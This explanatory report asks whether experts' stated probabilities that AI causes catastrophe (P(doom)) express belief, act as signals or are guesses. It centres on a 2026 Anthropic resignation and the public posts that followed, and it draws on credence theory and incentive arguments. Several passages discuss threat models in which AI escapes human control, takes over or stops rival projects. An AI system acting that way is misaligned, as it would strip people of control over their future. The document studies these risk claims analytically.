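# Expert Probabilities of Catastrophe: Beliefs, Signals or Neither

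## What a stated probability of catastrophe is, and why its sincerity is disputed

A stated probability of catastrophe is the number a person gives when asked how likely a disaster is to end humanity or come close to it. People have given such numbers for nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes, but they now give them most often for artificial intelligence (AI), where the number is informally called P(doom). People who hear these numbers disagree about whether they report what the speaker believes, are meant to influence an audience, or were made up because somebody wanted a number.

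That disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI's builders believe "that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and reports that he denied this was a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that night that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any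 human.

The quoted sentence with "we" attributes to a group the belief that something could happen, whereas the one with "I" gives only Hubinger's number for it. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces a follow-up post in which he narrowed the claim further, saying that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

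Within two days Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Many people took it as a warning, and Senator Bernie Sanders called colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers, but others saw it as publicity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the public took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Alex Kantrowitz complained in Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* that the only two opinions getting through were that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that the warnings are marketing, neither of which he accepted.

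### What P(doom) refers to

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* defines P(doom) as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that people disagree about what counts as "doom". Some mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which humans survive but no longer control their society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several more ways in which two speakers can mean different things by the term. They may have different timeframes in mind, such as death within five to ten years or within a century or two. They may also differ on whether to assume that someone builds superintelligence or to account for the chance that nobody does.

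The event people count as doom can affect their stated probabilities more than any disagreement about AI. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice, who says 90% because she thinks humanity will very probably lose control of its future, though she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. The commenter also imagines Bob, who says about 5%. He thinks loss of control is 95% likely, but he considers it an acceptable tradeoff and does not count it as doom. Their figures differ by 85 points even though they expect much the same future. Two Anthropic colleagues also described different events on the night of Coxon's post. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans, while Samuel Marks, Axios reports, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a wider category.

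Time spans are just as easily confused. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, roughly four years off, and Hubinger of the next ten years. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attaches the 10% to "this decade", which cuts Hubinger's period by more than half. If the hazard rate (the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before) is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year and a risk over fifty years of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Two people with the same view could therefore say "10%" and "41%" if one meant ten years and the other fifty. The hazard from AI may not be constant, but the two figures cannot be compared unless their time spans are given.

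Then there is the condition. Write S for the event that someone builds superintelligence within the period and D for doom. The overall probability is

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

Suppose two forecasters both think doom without superintelligence is too unlikely to matter. One gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving and a 15% chance of causing disaster if it does. The other gives it a 15% chance of arriving and a 90% chance of causing disaster if it does. Both will report a P(doom) of 13.5%, but they would probably want quite different things from a government. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. To turn that warning into an overall P(doom), a reader also has to guess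 whether anyone will build superintelligence and how good alignment will be by then.

Some of the best-known estimates look alike but cover different things. Bove (2023) reports Christiano's earlier figure in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. The survey result comes from Grace and colleagues, who questioned 1,580 researchers with papers at large AI conferences. Alexander (2026) quotes the wording in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

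| Who | Number | Event | Time span | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takes over, with many or most humans dead | None in the headline | Bove |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
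| Over half of 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | At least 10% | Human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the quoted wording | Alexander |

Only Hubinger's figure comes with both a definite event and a deadline. Amodei's 25% is the highest number in the table, but it describes the vaguest event, so it doesn't show that he is more pessimistic than Hubinger. Other figures are even less specific. Axios lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%, without saying which kind of doom either man had in mind. News reports do leave out qualifications, and some of these speakers may have been more exact than their coverage, but the public debate still relies on the figures as reported.

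Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to make AI extinction a subject of debate, wishes people would stop using the term "p(doom)". The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints his reasons. He argues that a useful probability of doom depends on what people do about it, and that speakers who give the same number may have very different pictures of how AI works. He also argues that most people lack the training in calibration they would need to express such a number meaningfully (a calibrated forecaster's 10% events happen about one time in ten). Finally, he describes the intuitions behind the number as "pretty rough log-odds", which people may distort by forcing them into a figure.

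Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If someone who states 10% is unsure of those odds by a factor of three in either direction, their range is about 3.6% to 25%, which the single figure doesn't show.

Yudkowsky's last complaint is that people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a badge that tells others what kind of person is speaking. He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Several commenters found that no clearer, since it leaves open whose policy he means and how much risk may remain once the policy is in place. His complaints still matter here because a better question would resolve only some of them. It would help if the original question is ambiguous, but a more careful definition of doom will not help much if the speaker has no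 number in mind or is using one to show what kind of person they are.

### Beliefs and messages

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A standard way to explain it is through choices. A person whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.1 will regard ten pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains. A stated probability is the number a person gives when asked, whether or not it matches their credence.

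A signal is an act or state whose function is to change what an audience believes or does. A signal is cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing to send it and nobody can verify it. A costly signal is an act that informs the audience because someone who did not mean it would have to give up too much to do it.

Selling a used car involves all of these. The owner tells a buyer she is 95% sure that the engine will last another year, which is her stated probability. Privately she would put it at 60%, which is her credence. Her remark is a signal because she makes it in order to sell the car, and it is cheap talk because she can say 95% as easily as 60% and the buyer cannot check her credence. Suppose the buyer would pay £500 extra for a promise to replace the engine if it fails within the year, and a replacement would cost her £2,000. With a 40% credence in failure, she expects the promise to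 cost her £800, so she does not offer it. A seller who really was 95% sure would expect it to cost £100 and would offer it. A buyer who is offered the guarantee can therefore infer, as he could not from the remark, that the seller's credence in failure is below 25%, the point at which £500 covers the expected cost, but he cannot tell whether it is 5% or 20%.

By this standard, the figure in Hubinger's post is cheap talk, which can be perfectly honest. He could have typed 1% or 30% with the same effort, and nobody can check. Writing about extinction under his own name, shortly before his employer's share sale, may well have hurt him in some way, but choosing 5% instead would hardly have changed that. Coxon did more than talk. He gave up his job before any of his shares had vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Like the car guarantee, his resignation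 may show that a fear is real without showing how large a probability goes with it.

### Three readings of one number

On the belief reading, a stated probability is, at least roughly, the speaker's credence, and that credence influences how they reason and plan. Coxon's testimony supports this reading. He says that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express the same fear in private. If he is right, an audience can lead speakers to understate the risk as well as overstate it.

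On the signal reading, the speaker chooses the number, or chooses to publish it, for its effect on other people. The suspected audience may be investors and customers, regulators, or fellow members of a subculture in which, King complains, a high P(doom) has become a mark of belonging. The economist and columnist Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* on 23 September 2026 that people make forecasts for many purposes, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to help with a decision. He retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king. Whatever he believed about the stars, this forecast gave Louis a reason to keep him alive.

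The remaining possibility is that the speaker has no single settled belief behind the number, and forms a figure from fears, arguments and hunches when a conversation calls for one. Hinton comes close to describing himself this way. He told CNN, in remarks that Axios quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", yet he still gives 10–20%. A person can be firmly convinced that the risk is serious and still invent the percentage, but Hinton's remark suggests that the percentage carries less information than the conviction. Hubinger's case is a little different because he offered his figure "unprompted", as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. However, his figure of ">10%" is only a lower bound, and a round one.

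A statement can express a belief and also be a signal. A doctor who tells a patient that smoking will probably kill him believes it, and also wants him to quit. Even *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues only that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch, and the people who issue them could still be sincere. So evidence that a warning serves the speaker's interest does not by itself show that the speaker doesn't believe it. The two readings conflict when the speaker would give a different number if nobody were listening.

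### Sincerity, action and accuracy

Much of the September argument ran together three questions that have separate answers: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the number guides what the speaker does, and whether the number is accurate. The computer scientist Cal Newport took the Anthropic statements at face value and was furious about them. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he regards the fear as real but mistaken. Kantrowitz likewise calls the percentages guesswork but grants that many in Silicon Valley earnestly believe AI could harm humanity. A salesman, on the other hand, could exaggerate the probability he privately believes and happen to state the true risk.

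Whether a speaker believes a stated probability and whether the figure is well founded are separate questions. People sincerely believe many things they cannot calculate, so a critic cannot conclude that a speaker is selling something just because nobody could calculate the figure. Axios reporters found people inside the laboratories increasingly frightened, and concluded that it would be reckless not to take them seriously, given that they see models the public has not seen. That is a fair reason to listen to them, but a weaker reason to accept 10% rather than 1%, since nobody has learned from an unreleased model how often superintelligence causes a catastrophe.

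The question about action is the hardest. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, finds a contradiction in a company that fears its technology could lead to mass destruction and keeps building more powerful versions. Coxon, who thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly, gives an explanation other than disbelief. He says his former colleagues understand the stakes and expect that if they stop, someone less careful will get there first. A person who expects this might sincerely put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and still decide to carry on. How people act on a probability depends on what else they believe and want, so a gap between words and conduct shows insincerity only after one has worked out how a sincere person would act.

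Accuracy is the hardest of these to settle. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. As Harford observes, waiting does not work well when the prediction is that everyone dies. Tetlock now takes part in a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives, because people will be around to count those. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2030 below 0.5%. This report covers whether such estimates are sincere and whether they guide action, not whether these forecasters or Hubinger are closer to the truth. Sincerity and influence on action can both be studied now. A researcher can ask the same person the question in different words, look at how that person saves and plans, and find out what they stand to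 gain or lose by their answer.

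## The view that the numbers report beliefs

The simplest explanation of Hubinger's ">10%" is that he thinks the chance is above 10% and said so. That explanation needs defending, because it isn't obvious what it means to think the chance is above 10%. Few people have distinct feelings for 10% and 7%. If nothing in a person's mind or conduct corresponds to the number, it can be neither an honest report nor a dishonest one.

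### Degrees of belief as guides to choice

The standard account of degrees of belief goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about things they take for granted.

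His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of the two roads is probably right. He sets off along it, sees someone across the fields, and wonders whether to go and ask. His decision depends on how far away the person is, how much trouble the wrong road would cause, and how confident he already is. Suppose the wrong road would waste an hour, and he would spend at most six minutes going to ask. If p is his credence that he is on the right road, asking saves him (1 − p) × 60 minutes on average. At his limit, (1 − p) × 60 = 6, so p is 0.9. His willingness to walk therefore gives his credence a number, even if he has never thought of one.

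A traveller thinks there is a 10% chance that he is on the wrong road, and he keeps going. His doubt shows in how far out of his way he would go to check, so someone who watched only his direction would think he had none.

Bets measure the same thing more neatly, as with the ten-pence ticket for rain. Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra hundred pounds matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people love or hate gambling itself. So he worked out how to derive both a person's values and her credences from her preferences alone.

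He starts with a proposition she does not care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. If she prefers one prize to another but doesn't mind which she gets on heads and which on tails, her credence in heads must be one half. He can then use the coin to build a scale of value. If she finds a middling prize exactly as good as a toss-up between the best prize and the worst, its value to her is halfway between theirs, and he can use further tosses to divide the scale as finely as he likes.

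Now take any other proposition, such as rain tomorrow. Call the value of the best prize A and the value of the worst C. Offer her a gamble that pays the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, and find the certain prize, of value v, that she regards as equally good. Her credence in rain is

(v − C) / (A − C).

If A is 100, C is 0 and she would be just as happy with a certain prize worth 10, her credence is 0.1.

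In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of these numbers and instead treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. They are the numbers a person's choices must fit to be consistent. So someone whose choices fit no such numbers seems to have no exact credence to report, however strongly she feels.

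Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007) that accounts of this kind fail, whether they reduce credence to betting, use bets only to measure it, or define it by preferences in general, as Ramsey did. They imagine a Zen monk who is confident about which mountain he sees across a valley but has no preferences, so no bet or choice would reveal his confidence. They recommend treating degree of belief as a basic concept, which a theory of rational belief uses without defining it in other terms.

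Offering a bet can also change the credence it is supposed to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's credence in a proposition may differ from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. A man may be 80% confident that he will sleep well tonight and also think that he would lie awake if he had bet a thousand pounds on it. He will therefore rightly refuse odds that look attractive given his credence.

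A speaker who won't bet on her stated probability may still believe it. Bets on extinction have the further problem that nobody collects if it happens. These points offer the belief reading limited support, because choices, though imperfect evidence of credence, are still most of the evidence there is. If no refusal or choice could ever count against a stated probability, calling it a belief would give an audience no information about what the speaker will do.

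Even a perfectly rational agent's credence can't be inferred from her choices without knowing what she stands to lose. MacFarlane (2023), in *Belief*, imagines Sam, who can reach his lunch by walking along a narrow board. Sam's credence that he will get across is 0.99. Lunch is worth 1 to him, and going without it or falling into a shallow ditch is worth −1. Over the ditch, crossing has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, so he crosses. Over a chasm, where a fall is worth −1,000, the same credence gives an expected value of −9.01, so he goes hungry. At a credence of 0.999, he should cross the chasm too.

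MacFarlane also argues that ordinary belief has a different function from credence. His example is a person who has always heard that her ancestors grew rich by enslaving people, and who is ashamed of it. She must believe it to be ashamed of it, yet she may sensibly refuse a bet that pays her $1 if it is true and costs her $100 if it is false, because the bet is good only if her credence is above 100/101, or about 99%. In MacFarlane's view, what she believes depends on what she would accept as a reason when reasoning with others.

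That distinction fits Hubinger's post rather well, since the belief he shares with his colleagues can be a reason for policy even if the credence behind his own ">10%" is imprecise. Most of the historical evidence is about whether people at AI companies sincerely hold the belief, and evidence that they do is therefore only partial evidence that their numbers match their credences.

### Fears older than the companies

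Scott Alexander set out that evidence in Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, in response to people who think the warnings are a corporate plot. He argued that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried.

Sam Altman is his clearest case. Ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." This was in the first of two posts, which explained why people should fear such machines. The second explained how governments should regulate them. Altman had planned to write only about regulation, and added the first post after people who read his drafts made it clear that he needed to explain the danger. If he had been inventing the danger for effect, he would hardly have planned to leave out the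 argument for it.

Altman's full post is milder than the famous sentence. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen, but he ranked machine intelligence above them because it could kill every human. He gave no percentages and guessed that machine intelligence was still decades away.

Alexander cites Elon Musk's statements from 2014, when Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight. After an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, Musk agreed to give the cause $10 million. The pledge was not a great sacrifice for a billionaire, but it was more than talk, and few customers or investors can have been watching.

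Dario Amodei's case is more complicated than Alexander makes it. He traces Amodei's discussion of the risk to a debate with Yudkowsky on 27 October 2013. This was a meeting that Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part, but according to MIRI's summary (2014), he was often on the less worried side. Yudkowsky described an AI that pursues smiling faces instead of human happiness, and so tiles the universe with them. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI built to answer questions.

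In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei asks about perceptual systems whose workings nobody fully understands. He says he is sceptical that an AI using such methods "would necessarily be dangerous", though he can see how it might be. He took the subject seriously enough to spend hours on it when it was no part of his job, but these are not the remarks of someone who already thought there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. The transcript is good evidence that his interest is old, but it doesn't show that he held this estimate at the time. He arrived at that figure sometime between 2013 and 2025, the same years in which he went from biophysics to running an AI company, though he may simply have learned more.

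By 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI. That July, jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, described him as a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk, and reported his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with present-day problems. The same month, Amodei gave an interview to the 80,000 Hours careers podcast, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). In the passages that Alexander quotes, Amodei says that the safety team so far consists of himself and Paul Christiano, and wonders how to make competing organisations cooperate once they see how powerful AI is. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money, which suggests that Brockman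 didn't see talk of catastrophe as a way to raise it.

All this makes it very hard to argue that the companies invented the fear to sell AI. The fear is older than the commercial incentive, and it may have helped lead Amodei to start a company, since he and others left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic in 2021.

The quotations from 2013 to 2017 don't show whether today's numbers are free of the incentive, because nobody in them states a probability to compare with the later ones. If Altman or Amodei would have said 5% in 2015 and says 20% now, the change might be due entirely to evidence or partly to his company's interests, and the old quotations would be the same either way. Even in those years, concern about AI could earn a person respect in the effective altruism movement, and MIRI introduced Amodei, Steinhardt and Karnofsky as members of that community. Amodei may not have lost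 any of that respect by disagreeing with Yudkowsky that day, since Karnofsky also had doubts about MIRI's strategy.

Alexander also argues from outside experts, without relying on anyone's biography. He cites the survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the public warnings that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began making in 2023. Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. If owning an AI company made people predict doom, we would expect LeCun to predict it rather than Hinton and Bengio.

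Alexander goes further and says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who have left or were never there. His evidence doesn't show this, because he lists names rather than comparing rates, and people who resign in order to warn the public are bound to be worried. But the list does show that plenty of people with no company shares to support say the same thing, so a salary from Anthropic isn't needed to explain why someone would say it. The salary could still make the number they give somewhat higher or lower.

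In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a related argument from the amount of writing on the danger. He notes that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers about it since at least 2008, and that Yudkowsky and others have spent some two decades explaining what they believe and why, even when the subject was science fiction. People who want to mislead an audience don't usually give critics that much reasoning to examine. His argument carries some extra weight because he doesn't share their conclusion. He intuitively finds it too silly to believe, but thinks the people who hold it have earned the right to be treated as sincere.

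In the late 2000s, the most popular story of how AI would kill everyone involved self-replicating nanotechnology. In his essay, Goedecke now ranks an engineered pathogen as the most plausible means, so the proposed mechanism has changed but the conclusion hasn't. A sympathetic reader will say that the worry was always about a more intelligent adversary, whatever weapon it used, and a less sympathetic one that the conclusion never depended on any particular argument. Either way, the conviction looks settled and sincere.

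But Goedecke uses "AI researcher" for anyone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone, so his claim that AI researchers believe it doesn't show how many people who build AI do. The two decades of reasoning are also largely the work of Yudkowsky and his circle. An executive who adopted the idea later may hold it just as honestly, but their essays aren't evidence that he does.

### Why a believer might stay

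Many people still doubt that these experts believe their own estimates. They reason that anyone who thought their employer's product had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would surely quit.

In an invented example, a safety researcher at an AI company might put the probability of catastrophe at 10.00% if she stays in her job and 10.01% if she leaves, because her replacement would be slightly less careful. By staying, she lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is 800,000 deaths avoided in expectation. She therefore has a very strong reason to stay, even though she thinks AI development may well end in disaster.

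She might still think the risk is about 10% but believe that her work mostly helps the company go faster, so that the probability is 10.01% if she stays and 10.00% if she leaves. The same 800,000 expected deaths would then be a reason to resign.

| Invented case | Risk if she stays | Risk if she leaves | Choice that lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her replacement would be less careful | 10.00% | 10.01% | Stay |
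| Her work mainly speeds the company up | 10.01% | 10.00% | Leave |
| She is far more pessimistic | 50.00% | 50.01% | Stay |
| She is far more optimistic | 1.01% | 1.00% | Leave |

In these cases the pessimist should stay and the optimist should go. Write L for how bad the catastrophe would be, and B for everything else she would gain by leaving, after subtracting what she would lose. She does better to stay if

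L × (P(catastrophe if I leave) − P(catastrophe if I stay)) > B.

The 10% doesn't appear in the formula, but it does have some indirect influence. Nobody can take 0.01 percentage points off a risk of 0.005%. And if her work removes a thousandth of whatever risk there is, it does ten times as much good at 10% as at 1%. Still, she can't infer from the size of the risk whether her presence makes it larger or smaller.

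The calculation so far assumes that she cares about strangers. Suppose instead that she cares only about herself and values her own life at $10 million, another invented figure. One chance in ten thousand of dying then costs her $1,000, so she would stay for any decent salary, even if she thought that staying made the catastrophe more likely. That would be disgraceful, but it would not show that her 10% was insincere, because her own share of the danger is small.

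This defence works better for employees than for the people who run the companies. One researcher among thousands can plausibly say that she changes the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. A chief executive who decides how fast the company moves presumably raises or lowers the risk by much more, and so has less excuse for not having worked out which.

### How insiders defend staying

Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, gave his reasons in the same week as Hubinger. Speaking for himself, he said that commercial incentives and competition with less safety-conscious developers keep companies developing AI, according to Asianet Newsable. Of these, only the competition is a reason to think that leaving would raise the risk. Commercial incentives explain why companies continue, and a critic of Anthropic could give the same explanation.

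Goedecke describes a more ambitious defence. Many people who fear superintelligence also think it is humanity's best hope of surviving in the long run, provided someone works out how to align it. Many also expect that the first AI to become good at improving itself will outpace all the others, and that its first act will be to stop every rival project. There would then be only one winner, and it would matter enormously who it was. If someone believes this and thinks the other contenders are less careful, the danger gives them a reason to work harder.

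But arriving first reduces the risk only if the first company can control what it builds. Marks concedes that present techniques can merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and he describes the industry's tentative plan as building AI that will align its successors better than humans can align today's systems. Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. A careful company's win matters less if the company knows little about alignment. Coxon seems to have left for a similar reason. Asianet Newsable reports that he joined Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety and concluded that even earnest efforts could not make the work responsible without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

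Paul Christiano joined OpenAI that month while citing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" (quoted by Goedecke) in the very near term. Goedecke also names him as the main proponent of the view that AI will improve more gradually, so he probably did not join because of the theory of a single sudden winner. Coxon and Christiano both fear that AI will slip out of control soon, yet Coxon left a laboratory and Christiano joined one. Their employment is good evidence of what each expects to achieve in a laboratory, but very weak evidence of how likely either thinks catastrophe is.

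Geoffrey Hinton doubts that the insiders are weighing the right options. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News that it was good that Anthropic at least warned of the dangers, but he was not convinced that it should press on in case China gets there first. He said one could join the more careful company "in the hope they get there first and worry about safety", or try to slow everything down, which he favours.

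His alternative adds an option missing from the stay-or-leave calculation. The researcher in that calculation thinks the risk is 10.00% if she stays and 10.01% if she leaves, but the second figure is for leaving quietly. If she thought that leaving and campaigning for a slowdown would bring the risk to 9.98%, staying would be better than leaving quietly but worse than leaving to campaign. An insider who says "if I left, someone less careful would take my place" is arguing only against leaving quietly.

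A company can reply that it can race and campaign at the same time. Suppose (inventing numbers again) that two companies each regard the other as the careless one, and that each puts the risk at 10% if both race, 11% if it alone stops, and 3% if both stop. Each should then, by its own estimates, keep racing for as long as the other does, but would much prefer that both stopped. Such a company could sincerely warn of catastrophe, go on building, and ask governments to restrain everyone. Several AI companies now behave roughly like this. But at most one of the two can be right about which is the careless one, and both will find the belief comfortable.

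The researcher's private estimate has the same weakness. Suppose she reached her 0.01 points by judging that her safety work lowers the risk by 0.03 and that her work making the models more capable raises it by 0.02. If the second figure should have been 0.04, she is raising the risk by 0.01 points instead of lowering it. A person who is unsure of the odds of catastrophe by a factor of three can hardly claim to know one employee's effect on them to within a hundredth of a point. She can't run an experiment to find out which figure is right, and whether or not a catastrophe happens, the outcome won't show what she contributed.

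She also has an interesting, well-paid job, and to keep it with a clear conscience she needs to be generous to herself about only one of those guesses. She can do that without changing her 10%, which may be entirely honest. A critic who suspects that self-interest has influenced her reasoning should check the 0.01 first.

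## The view that the numbers are signals

Self-interest could affect the number a researcher gives, as well as her reasons for staying in her job. She might give a higher or lower figure than she believes because of how she expects people to react. She might also come to believe a figure because of how people treat those who believe it, in which case she would be giving it sincerely.

Critics of the AI companies usually suspect that the numbers are meant as a message to outsiders. Philosophers who study belief have written more about signals people send to their own group. The two theories need different evidence, because an executive who frightens customers to sell software knows what he is doing, while someone who has picked up her friends' opinions probably doesn't.

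### Warnings for outsiders

In a late 2024 essay, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely writes that critics on the left popularised the idea that AI companies spread fear for their own benefit. The Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later took up versions of it. People who hold the idea disagree about how the companies benefit.

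The simplest suggestion is that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. A customer who hears that a program's successors might overpower humanity may conclude that the current program is capable enough to handle routine work such as invoices. Serazio's argument that extinction warnings double as a sales pitch depends on this inference, as does the suspicion of "fear marketing" before Anthropic's share sale. The warning gives the customer little selfish reason not to buy, because he can't escape extinction by turning down an AI subscription, whereas he could avoid the danger of a car with a 10% chance of exploding by not buying it.

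Another theory is that talk of extinction helps AI companies influence regulation. In one version, which Lovely describes, it helps them postpone regulation indefinitely. Legislators who think the real danger will come from superintelligence may leave current products alone. In a rival version, the companies want rules soon, provided that competitors can't afford to follow them. Suppose a law required safety tests costing $50 million for each new model. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on the tests, but a start-up with $40 million in the bank couldn't afford them. A frightening number could help such a law pass, because people readily accept strict licensing for dangerous things.

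Critics also say that talk of AI catastrophe is a distraction. Harford complains that the "AI merchants" have drawn public attention away from nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics. Some of the critics Lovely describes think that the companies want to hide the harm AI already does and its embarrassing failures. Both complaints rely on attention being limited, so that a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on other problems.

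These theories imply different messages. An advertiser would want the product to sound powerful now, whereas a company trying to delay regulation would want the danger to sound remote. When Hubinger narrowed his warning to future superintelligence, he made it a weaker advertisement and a stronger case for delay. He also wrote what anyone who held that opinion would write. If a critic counts both "our product is dangerous" and "our present product is safe" as publicity, nothing the company says could prove him wrong.

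Critics also need to separate a warning's effect from its purpose. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes signals, which exist for the signaller's benefit, from cues, which happen to be informative. A wolf can tell from an injured deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the deer doesn't limp to inform the wolf. Similarly, Harford may be right that warnings about AI distract people from climate change, even if every speaker is sincere and has no wish to distract anyone.

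### Whether the companies gain

Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. AI is unpopular in the United States, and politicians responded to the Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses. The companies have to grow quickly to justify their valuations and prepare their share sales, and he thinks the warnings could reduce their revenue and hurt those sales. He does think individuals who speak out can benefit through podcasts, book deals and jobs with anti-AI lobby groups. That might give a departing researcher a motive that her former employer doesn't share, but Kantrowitz doesn't think it invalidates her warning.

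Whether a warning benefits a company financially depends on amounts that are hard to estimate. Suppose a warning adds 2% to the company's value by making its product seem powerful, but also adds five percentage points to the chance of a pause that would cut the value by 60%. The warning then adds 3% to the expected loss from a pause, so the company ends up 1% worse off. If the warning added only two points to the chance of a pause, the added loss would be 1.2% and the company would gain overall. Kantrowitz's reply is therefore strongest for September 2026, when politicians were already talking about pauses. An executive a few years earlier could have thought a pause very unlikely. Somebody may also have tried to get good publicity and misjudged it.

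Lovely replies that if talk of extinction was good for business, the heads of the big technology companies should have been among its keenest promoters. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and those nine accounted for half the growth in the S&P 500 share index over the previous two years. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. He found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm who had said explicitly that AI threatens humanity's existence.

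Most of the others played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and has perhaps gained more from AI than anyone, compared AI to a microwave oven. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Google's Sundar Pichai told CBS that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

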